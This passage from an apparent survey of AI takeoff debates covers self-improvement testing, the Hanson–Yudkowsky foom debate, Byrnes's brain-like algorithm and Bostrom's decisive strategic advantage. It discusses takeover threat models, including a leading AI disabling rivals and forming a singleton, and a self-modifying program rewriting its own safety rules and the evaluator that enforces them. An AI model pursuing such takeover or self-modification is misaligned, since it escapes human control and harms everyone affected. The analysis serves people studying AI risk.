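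They also regard testing as the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. The number of internal states a program can be in grows exponentially with its number of variables, so a more complex AI needs far more testing to expose hidden failures. This counts against a redesign that changes many parts at once, because the tests have to cover new interactions between all of them.

But large gains take less testing to confirm than small ones. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a chess program 1% better than its predecessor. They say that confirming the improvement takes more than 10,000 games, about a day's work for a home computer, and that the result might be 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even that would be weak evidence. If no games are drawn, the newer of two equally good programs would lead by at least that much about one time in six. A convincing result would take around 40,000 games,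 compared with only about 100 for a program that won 60% of its games.

Small changes are therefore easier to check for damage than large ones, but their benefits are harder to detect. A system can save time by testing them in batches, but the results then show only whether the whole batch helped.

### Two hundred small changes or one redesign

The choice depends heavily on how well tests catch damage. Suppose a system makes 200 small changes, each with a 1% chance of doing damage that goes unnoticed. If the risks are independent, the system has a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of remaining intact, so a single redesign with a 50% chance of failure looks much safer.

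Better tests improve both methods. Suppose they catch 90% of harmful changes, and the system returns to its previous version whenever a test fails. Each accepted small change now has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the system has about an 82% chance of being intact after 200 of them. With equally good tests, the system can retry the redesign until a version passes, and that version has a 91% chance of being sound. The redesign still has better odds, but only if the tests work as well on an unfamiliar architecture as on a small edit.

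| Share of damage that tests catch | Sound after 200 small changes | Sound after an accepted redesign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 50% |
| 90% for both | 82% | 91% |
| 90% for small changes, 50% for a redesign | 82% | 67% |

The redesign loses its advantage once the tests miss more than about 22% of its failures.

Backups help small changes more than they help a redesign. Suppose the system saves a copy after every 20 changes and then runs an inspection that finds any damage. A block of 20 comes through intact 82% of the time. Otherwise, the system restores the last undamaged copy and repeats the block. On average it makes about 245 changes to get 200 sound ones, which is roughly a fifth more work. A redesign under the same inspection takes two complete attempts on average.

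The figures of 1% and 50% are invented, and judging a system only by whether it stays "intact" ignores how serious the damage is. Two hundred changes at 1% produce two faults on average, and a system might work well enough with two faulty parts, whereas a failed redesign may not work at all. But the faults may also combine. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations. Bugs that don't affect performance are the hardest to detect, so they can accumulate over the generations until together they break something. They might break the system's ability to judge its successors, and its tests would then begin to pass bad changes. By that time the backups may contain the same bugs. Restoring a backup also can't undo effects outside the system, such as money already spent.

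Some researchers keep returning to proof because of the same arithmetic. For a system to have a 90% chance of coming through a billion self-modifications intact, the risk per change can be only about one in ten billion. Testing can't practically establish a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so one in ten billion would take about 30 billion trials for each change. A proof could do better if its axioms described the system correctly. Yampolskiy suspects that small changes have an advantage here too, because it may be easier to prove slightly modified code safe again than to prove a new program safe from scratch.

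### When every small step makes things worse

A system that tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements can still get stuck at a local optimum, even with backups and good tests. For example, a system might have one component that writes information to memory and another that reads it, both using an inefficient format, and score 70 on some test. If only one component switches to a better format, the reader can't read what the writer stores, and the score falls to 20. If both switch, the score rises to 90. The system will stay at 70 because it rejects each change on its own. More careful testing won't help, since each change does lower the score when made alone.

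One solution is Yudkowsky's coordinated upgrade, which changes both components together. A system might find the right pair by luck, but if 20 components had to change at once and each had ten possible new versions, there would be 10^20 combinations. The system would then need to understand the design or have some other guide to the search. The need for such coordinated changes is the main theoretical case for radical redesign. A system could also keep a backup, accept a temporary loss, and see whether the next few changes make up for it. Yampolskiy points out that a system guaranteed never to become less intelligent, even temporarily, may be impossible if the range of possible designs contains local peaks.

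Another option is to build the new part beside the old one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that an idealised self-modifying program can replace even the code that does the modifying, in three steps. It stores the new code as inactive data, hands control to it, and then overwrites the old code. The program can still modify itself after each of the first two steps, and after the third if the new code works. In the example above, a system could install a new writer and reader while the old pair was still running, and test them together before switching.

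A redesign can thus consist of small steps, which blurs the contrast between the two schools. Zhang and colleagues go further and prove that their program can reach any other program through a finite chain of working versions. Hill-climbing can still get stuck in local optima, because the versions in this chain have to work but don't have to get better. The process could also take longer than the age of the universe, since the program in their proof counts through possible texts until it reaches the right one.

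### Limits that apply to both methods

Several obstacles in Yampolskiy's survey would affect a self-improving system however it chose its changes. Physics limits computation, though he thinks present machines are very far from those limits. Some problems, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution, which leaves no room for improvement. Repeatedly applying a tool to itself also stops producing improvements eventually. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, can be run on its own code, but he suggests that the first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, with nothing left to gain after a few more.

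What counts as better can also be unclear. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, neither is simply better than the other. A Gödel machine avoids this question only because its designers have already answered it in the utility function. And a system that has become more capable than any person would have to measure abilities that nobody has designed a test for.

Some of the more sweeping arguments are weaker. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the nth by running it and counting to n, so the only extra information needed is n itself, and even a million takes only 20 binary digits to write down. But the proof applies to a system that learns nothing from outside, and information in this sense is not the same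 as ability. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes a great deal of work. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by starting from the rules and playing against itself.

Yampolskiy also attempts to prove that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program cannot solve a problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. The argument works only if "can solve" covers everything the program might ever become. By that definition, a newborn can already do calculus, even though the child still has to learn it.

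A more serious difficulty is that a self-improving system might be too complex for its own intelligence to understand. He compares it to a squirrel, which cannot understand how its own brain works. If each improvement made the system more complicated, it might even lose an understanding it once had. He adds that a complete model of itself would fill all of a system's memory and leave no room for the results.

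### Where the formal question stands in 2026

Computer scientists have a partial answer to the objection about memory. A short program can print its own complete source code by storing a compact description of itself and using it twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. Zhang and colleagues use the same technique to build a program that recovers its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified successor. A full self-description is therefore possible, but the simulation still takes time and memory, so they limit the number of steps.

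They then show that if the program accepts a change only on a proof of the kind Schmidhuber required, it makes exactly the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine, and so has the same guarantee of optimality on the same assumptions. If it instead judges a change by simulated behaviour, it always reaches a verdict, but it cannot detect harm that appears after the simulation ends, even one step later.

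A better evaluator cannot remove this choice entirely. The logician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues apply this theorem to the property of being an improvement. The theorem covers arbitrary programs, so a system might still be able to judge the successors it designs, especially if it designs them to be easy to check. To deal with the Löbian obstacle, Zhang and colleagues require only approximate trust in the successor over the length of the simulation, rather than a proof that it will always be trustworthy.

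A program that can rewrite all of its code can rewrite any safety rule in that code, as well as the evaluator that enforces the rule. Only a barrier outside what the program can modify will hold unconditionally, as Lenat found with EURISKO.

In practice, self-improving systems built on language models use statistical tests instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after his Gödel machine but uses benchmark scores to judge its changes. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such systems will keep stalling until they have an adequate model of their own workings, but they don't claim to have proved this for language models. Their theorem that a complete self-description is necessary applies to a program that can change every part of itself and gets no outside help in reading its own code. A laboratory can give an AI the code and weights of the system it is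 supposed to improve, so the theorem does not rule out a self-improvement loop that runs through a company's computers and staff.

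## The debate over whether one system would outrun the world, 2008–2013

A self-improving AI would share the world with people and machines that are also making improvements. To outrun them all, it would have to gain more from its own work than from buying what everyone else had made. J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, thought this very unlikely.

### Hall's case for trade

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether any learning machine can keep improving without limit, given that the programs built to do so, including EURISKO, had all stopped improving. He thought it possible because the scientific community seems to do so. A single scientist can get stuck in a mistaken view of a problem, but members of a community have many different biases, and eventually one of them finds a view that fits. Hall concluded that self-improvement needs a community of AIs, each as able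 as a research scientist. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers instead, so any takeoff would come more slowly than people feared.

Hall made the economic argument in a 2008 conference paper, which he adapted the next year for the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He estimated that 30,000 people worked on improving AI, and assumed that together they improved it by about 60% a year, as fast as computer chips were improving under Moore's law. On those figures, each person's share was 0.002% a year, and a lone AI of human ability that worked only on itself would gain no more. If it instead worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware, it would benefit from the whole 60%.

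An AI would do better working alone only once it could match the whole market's rate of progress, and Hall thought this point would keep getting further away. Chip makers would also use cheap AI labour, so as an AI got better at designing chips, Intel would too. He said the conclusion holds even if the AI spends everything on self-improvement and 300 researchers are enough to sustain Moore's law.

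Hall also imagined all 30,000 researchers resigning, letting 30,000 AI copies replace them, and spending their salaries on servers to run the copies. If hardware and software both improved at the rate of Moore's law, this workforce would more than triple every year and equal about 5 billion people after a decade. He considered that an upper bound, because the slowest-improving component would hold back the rest.

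The lone AI does badly in the first calculation because it is one researcher among 30,000. A project that ran 30,000 copies on its own computers would do about half of the world's AI research and would have much less to gain from trade. Hall's argument depends on how much of the world's research one project does. It also assumes that the best improvements are for sale, but a company may prefer to keep an improvement secret and use it itself. Yudkowsky replied in a comment under the essay and pointed readers to the posts he had just written in a debate with Robin Hanson.

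### A firm that improves its own tools

In 2008, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts from late that year, a live debate from 2011, and Yudkowsky's later technical report. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.

Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in capability, in which one AI would become far smarter than anything else around over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". It could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. He did not say when this would happen. His institute hoped at the time to build a seed AI itself, so his forecast of a small team with a decisive idea also described its own plan.

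Hanson opened with a thought experiment about sets of tools that can be used to improve one another. He asked readers to imagine that they were considering an investment in UberTool, a firm that has found such a set. The firm plans to spend millions on improving its tools, use them to make its toolmakers more productive, and keep the main advances secret. It will enter other industries only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he thought that no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

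The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the century's most powerful invention years before almost anyone else, and his team was skilled, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

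Hanson doubted that a few more key insights, or even a trip forward in time to see modern software, would have saved the project. Besides key insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with a self-improving AI should be any different.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools left the engineers' brains unchanged. If handling documents takes a tenth of an engineer's time, even a perfect tool for it would speed up the work by only 11%. An AI that redesigned its own reasoning would improve the part responsible for nearly all the work. This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it doesn't refute Hanson's point about small insights, since better reasoning might need thousands of them too.

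### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky used four ideas to explain why progress sometimes jumps. In a cascade, one development makes several others possible, as language may have done for other human abilities. In a cycle, the same step repeats because each result sets off the next. An insight is an understanding that replaces much searching, as knowing the formula for an equation saves trying one number after another. Recursion occurs when the thing being improved also does the improving.

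He illustrated cycles in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that physicists built layer by layer in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits each one causes is called k. One split leads to nine more on average before the chain dies out if k is 0.9, and to 99 if k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the reaction can grow indefinitely. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57, so adding layer 57, which was much like layer 56, would turn a reaction that died out into one that sustained itself.

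If AI resembles a nuclear pile, then EURISKO's failure is weak evidence about its successors, because a slightly better program might cross the threshold. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the jump to come when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. He thought the ability to rewrite its own source code would not be enough. He also thought a slow takeoff would require many things to balance just right, because a self-reinforcing loop is more likely to die out or speed up sharply than to continue at a pace people find comfortable.

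Whether growth continues depends on k, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor was barely past the threshold, and its output took about two minutes to double, which left plenty of time to shut it down. Economies also reinvest what they produce, and they have grown for centuries without exploding. An AI could likewise cross the threshold but improve slowly enough for others to keep up.

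Hanson objected that economists had tested ideas such as growth and trade against many cases, but nobody had made successful predictions with "recursion" in Yudkowsky's sense. He warned that anyone can fit a new abstraction to a few past events without noticing that it was made to fit. Yudkowsky replied that human brains of much the same design had produced all the patterns in economic history, so those patterns might not hold if the brains changed. Both warnings seem fair, and together they leave very little evidence that both men would accept.

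### Chimpanzees, farmers and factories

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the human brain. It is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have been to the moon. Natural selection did not have to add a separate organ for each science. He inferred that a modest improvement in a mind's design can have enormous effects, and that the same might be true of an AI.

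Hanson credited human success mostly to culture. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes at length from a later book in which he argues that the difference in brains at first allowed only faster innovation, not better performance. In his view, humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. Such sharing plausibly has its own threshold, so a small difference in brains could have been enough to start it. In the 2011 debate he imagined a group of people with improved brains alone in a forest, and thought they would still lose to everyone else, who had inherited far more knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that other animals have had millions of years longer to accumulate knowledge and still cannot compete, because they lack the right kind of brain.

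Each had identified something humans needed. For AI, the question is whether a new system would have to build its own culture or could absorb ours. If it can read, it would start with the knowledge humans have already written down, so Hanson's forest is a poor comparison.

Hanson's own precedents were changes in the growth rate of the whole economy. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization. Another jump of similar proportions would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He therefore accepted that machine intelligence could bring extremely fast growth, but he doubted that one project would account for most of it.

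Farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming, but neither change left one small group in command. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be larger when past wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy from each other, follow shared standards or learn each other's secrets. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival. Farming and industry produced much less inequality, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

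Yudkowsky agreed with the factors but thought farming set "too low a standard". He had in mind two earlier occasions, neither of them farming or industry, when he believed one competitor had taken over the world. He also added factors of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. There are so few precedents that the choice of which ones to use nearly determines the answer. Hanson's list is more helpful because it reduces the dispute to whether rivals could copy a self-improving AI.

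### Whether improvements would spread

Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to copy one another's improvements. AI programs in 2008 had so little in common that nobody could take what one had learned and plug it into another. Even two AIs of the same design might each form their own concept of an apple after seeing one and build further ideas on it, and their thoughts would then be "written in a different language". He expected the barrier to rise at first as AIs became more sophisticated. An AI could modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the modification to another AI with different code, so the benefits would compound within the AI that made it.

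Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. Once people know what works, they adopt shared standards, and parts and ideas become easier to trade. On this view, the variety of AI designs in 2008 was a sign that the field was immature.

They also disagreed about whether progress would come from many small gains or a few insights. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued that most innovation consists of small gains made by hands-on builders and users, so the more people use a thing, the more it improves. Large systems with many parts should therefore improve smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. An AI kept secret in a laboratory would miss most of these gains. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was different. In 2011 he estimated that about ten insights stood between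 existing programs and a mind that could take off, and allowed that only one or two of them might be really important. A small team would be much more likely to find ten insights than thousands of them.

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky seemed to assume an AI would be mostly "written in the code". If a system's ability lies mainly in what it has learned, rewriting its code may improve it only slowly, because the new version still has to learn. Hanson took a similar view when he praised Lenat's Cyc project for its vast store of facts.

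Hanson's later book adds more reasons for doubt, fifteen in all. He argues, for instance, that high-level design had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI programs in 60 years of research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He compares the sudden local takeoff to the plot of a super-villain comic book. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader's complaint that the works Hanson cites often support his points less strongly than his confidence suggests.

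### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question that evidence could answer. He asked how much an AI would gain each time it used its improved thinking to improve its thinking further. The AI could invest in more copies of itself, larger or faster ones, or better-designed ones, and he expected better design to bring the highest returns.

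The human fossil record was one of his main sources of evidence. Brains grew over millions of years. If extra intelligence had brought sharply diminishing benefits, selection for it should have weakened and the growth should have tailed off. *New report*, his own summary of the work, adds that the pressure to be clever was probably increasing at the same time. This could have kept brains growing even if each addition helped less than the last, so the record is evidence against steeply falling returns but doesn't show that returns were rising.

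He thought a chess game suggested that people combine their intelligence inefficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat tens of thousands of people who voted online on each move. A single better mind may therefore do what a crowd of lesser ones cannot. But this was one hard-fought game, and a vote is a crude way to pool expertise. The evidence from chess programs is also hard to interpret. Each doubling of their speed has added a roughly constant number of points to their rating, which looks like a diminishing return. But every additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so here too, whether returns diminish depends on the scale used.

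Yudkowsky also drew on Moore's law. Chips improved exponentially for decades although the brains that designed them did not. He imagined researchers who thought a million times faster, for whom the time from Socrates to Alan Turing would pass in less than a day. He asked whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. They surely wouldn't need that long for the thinking, but they would still have to wait for factories and experiments. The historical trend also relied on a growing number of researchers.

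Yudkowsky was fairly open about how little these cases prove. A problem that was hard for evolution may be easy for human engineers, or the reverse, and an AI engineer would face different difficulties again. The fact that intelligence evolved here also doesn't show that it evolves easily, because there would be nobody to notice on planets where it failed to. In the 2013 report, he called the size of the returns an open problem and proposed that each side write down growth curves and specify which ones history had ruled out. Economists have since produced estimates.

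### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 one reader searched the debate's roughly 700 pages for predictions that later events had tested, and asked which debater's followers would have been more surprised by each result.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a working computer copy of a human brain? | Probably AI | Slightly more likely the copy | Yudkowsky, by a little |
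| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do better methods carry over from one AI to another? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on insight or on computing power? | Insight | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need what people already know? | Not much | Very much | Unclear |
| Are a few large insights enough? | Yes, about ten | No, progress takes many small ones | Unclear |

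The clearest result concerned computing power. People usually date the deep-learning boom to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a competition in 2012. Its makers trained it on graphics chips, which made a much larger network possible. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even of 1996, which gave little reason to expect such growth.

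Other readers thought this verdict too harsh. Researchers in 2008 might have got a long way with the design of a modern language model, even without modern chips. And running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. Insight has mattered, as the 700-fold fall in the computing power needed to match GPT-2 shows. But those savings accumulated over seven years, not in a week at a single laboratory, and in an industry that already had enormous computers. Yudkowsky had also conceded in his 2013 report that a large agency might develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the outset, which proved closer to the truth than the idea of a small team in a basement.

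Developers can average the weights of two networks to combine what they have learned, but this usually works only if both networks started from the same partly trained model. Separately trained language models can't easily exchange their internal concepts, as Yudkowsky said of the two AIs and the apple, and developers mostly train new models from scratch. But developers can train one model on the output of another, and most now use the same basic architecture, the transformer, so a published improvement to it helps nearly everyone. This supports Hanson on the point that matters most, because a rival that learns the method can rebuild the ability on its own computers.

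The evidence on human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games, and it surpassed programs that had studied them. Yudkowsky saw this as a defeat for Hanson's view. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, so Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter. But they absorb it in months, so it offers little protection against a newcomer.

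This kind of scoring requires a lot of judgement, because neither man had stated his predictions precisely and the main one, about what happens when AI can do AI research, had not been tested by 2023. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that Hanson's expectation of copied brains has made his version of the argument less relevant. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021.

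Hall's forecast has held up fairly well. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post in 2016, he recalled predicting a decade earlier that AI would begin to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in, bringing faster results that would attract still more money. He compared this to the boom in aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aeroplane in Paris. This kind of feedback loop runs through the whole economy and can start without any machine improving itself.

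### A brain in a box

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the case for a sudden local takeoff. He assumes that today's language models are the wrong kind of AI and expects someone to discover a learning algorithm more like the human brain's. He argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. People later invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design.

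Byrnes thinks such an AI could learn to think at a human level and speed on something like a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that training it would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train a leading language model in 2022. Once the new method did anything impressive, he expects it would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, and at most two calendar years, to far surpass people. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the equipment, so governments could not prevent this by watching a few large data centres.

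Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't need recursive self-improvement. In his account, the leap comes from the new algorithm, and one system could outrun the world before it was good enough at research to redesign itself. Self-improvement would then only shorten a period that was already short.

Critics replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models and run it on their largest computers long before anyone made it efficient enough for a graphics card. The method might start out a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take time even if the central idea was simple. The essentials of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but they took years to work out. Evolution also works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection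 of many partial improvements.

Byrnes answers part of this by arguing that partial versions may well exist but would do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice them until they were nearly complete. He compares the process to AlphaZero, which had to work up from nothing to the level of a skilled player and then needed little more to become far better than any human. His critics estimate that this last stage took 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and note that chess and Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range. The dispute depends on whether the early versions would be useful enough to attract competitors.

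He also had to explain why nobody had already found the algorithm, given how much money it would be worth. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof might turn out to be simple. He thought language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. There may still be a cheaper kind of AI to find. But language models are now much more than search engines, so they may help to find it, and any newcomer would have to outrun a world that already has them.

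### Whether the danger depends on a sudden takeoff

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people will get only one chance to give a superhuman AI the right goals. Readers disagreed about whether the argument still assumes a fast local takeoff.

Some thought that if AI systems gained power gradually, and many of them shared it, there might never be a single system on which everything depended. Developers could release imperfect models, see what went wrong and correct the next version, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023. One critic compared the process to genetically engineered humans slowly taking over more of the world's important jobs, who might end up in control without having seized it on any particular day.

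Defenders of the book replied that slow progress provides practice on easier problems but doesn't remove the hard one. They argued that at some point AI systems will be able to take control if their goals are wrong, and that nobody can learn from that failure afterwards. They added that a gradual transition could also pass the point of no return without obvious warning, for example because the economy already depended too heavily on AI for anyone to stop.

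Yudkowsky's conclusion can therefore hold even if the prediction he defended in 2008 is wrong, but only if at some stage a failure would be impossible to contain. A sudden local takeoff would make such a stage very likely. A gradual takeoff would reach it only if people, rival AI systems and institutions could no longer correct a system that goes wrong.

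## From a head start to a decisive advantage, 2014–2021

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) split the question into how long a takeoff would last and how far behind the second project would be when the takeoff began. If the first project completes its takeoff before the second has properly started its own, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

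### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of skilled work achieves little. Bostrom proposes no units for either and calls the formula qualitative. A takeoff might be fast because improvement gets easier or because the effort grows, and the formula separates these two reasons.

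The effort to improve a seed AI comes from the system itself, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world, such as chip makers whose products the project can buy. The system contributes very little at first. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where its contribution exceeds all the others combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also greatly increases the effort going into improving it.

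Bostrom works through two examples. In one, recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work, so its ability grows exponentially (a returns exponent of 1). In the other, people working at a steady rate double the system's ability every 18 months until the crossover. Steady effort can have that result only if each doubling of ability also halves the recalcitrance. Bostrom supposes that this continues while the AI adds its own growing effort, which raises the returns exponent from 1 towards 2. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months and the second less than five. Just under 18 months after the crossover, the system's ability has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the curve goes to infinity.

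The explosion in the second example depends on assuming that people's effort had been steady. Bostrom takes the 18-month doubling from the record of chips and software, but the effort behind that record was growing. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and growth after the crossover would be exponential and would never become infinite. Bostrom offers both examples only as illustrations.

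Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. A single missing insight might hold AI back for years, and AI might then move well past people once somebody found it. A system that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a machine's speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A program that ran on one PC could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. He calls such unused resources overhangs. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* thought that AI had probably already used up the overhangs in hardware and reading matter, and that each could give only a single boost. That has proved right for language models, which use both from the start.

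### How long the second project takes

If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, Bostrom thinks the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. To judge the cases in between, he looked at how long the runner-up took to match the leader in six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

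| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

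Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. Nine months after the first American fusion bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion. The 36-month gap in the table is measured to the first Soviet test of the full two-stage design. Bostrom also notes that the runner-up often had help from spies and published research, and that a rival's success proves the project is possible. Still, he concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

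A lead can be decisive even when two takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader could then disable the rival.

This assumes that the rival can't copy the leader. Bostrom thinks switching to a better approach could take many months, even for a rival able to watch the leader closely. When Katja Grace (writing as KatjaGrace, 2014) summarised this part of the book for the reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, a commenter asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, or that the code might not suit its computers. Neither sounds like a delay of many months. Bostrom's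 better argument is that an AI might keep its secrets more easily than a company does, because its parts would have no interests of their own and so no reason to defect to a competitor.

The founders of the leading project may lose control of it. Bostrom expects governments that see a takeoff coming to nationalise promising projects at home, and perhaps to steal or destroy those abroad. The Manhattan Project's scientists similarly did not decide how to use the bomb.

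### An advantage that nobody used

A project with a decisive advantage could use it to create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's examples include a democracy, a dominant AI, and a set of global rules with effective provisions for enforcement, so a singleton need not be a tyranny.

The closest precedent he gives is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated launching or threatening a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The American government proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that cheated. Stalin refused because he expected the Soviet side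 to lose every vote.

Bostrom lists several reasons why people might leave such an advantage unused. They are uncertain what would happen, they find it hard to act together, a takeover is costly, and many think some actions are wrong whatever the benefit. They also value extra resources less as they acquire more, so few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no state would risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding tenfold. An AI might have goals for which twice the resources are twice as good, and it would then accept gambles that a government would refuse.

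The United States may not have had a decisive advantage. One member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would also have had to get past Soviet air defences, with only a few bombs to drop. If so, the episode is weaker evidence about restraint than Bostrom suggests, and more useful for judging how large a lead has to be before it is decisive.

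### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano wrote a dissent for the same reading group. Like Hall, he thought that the rest of the world's researchers would outpace a small group. He added that such a group could generally earn more by selling its technology than by hoarding it, so new technologies usually spread. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A team that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to have the same output.

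One reader replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could steal from the world or gain control of its armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to plunder theirs without serious consequences.

His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* explains why he doubts such jumps will happen. A worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, though slightly less. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier and made enormous profits from a weaker one. The strongest AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AIs had already made richer, better armed and more alert.

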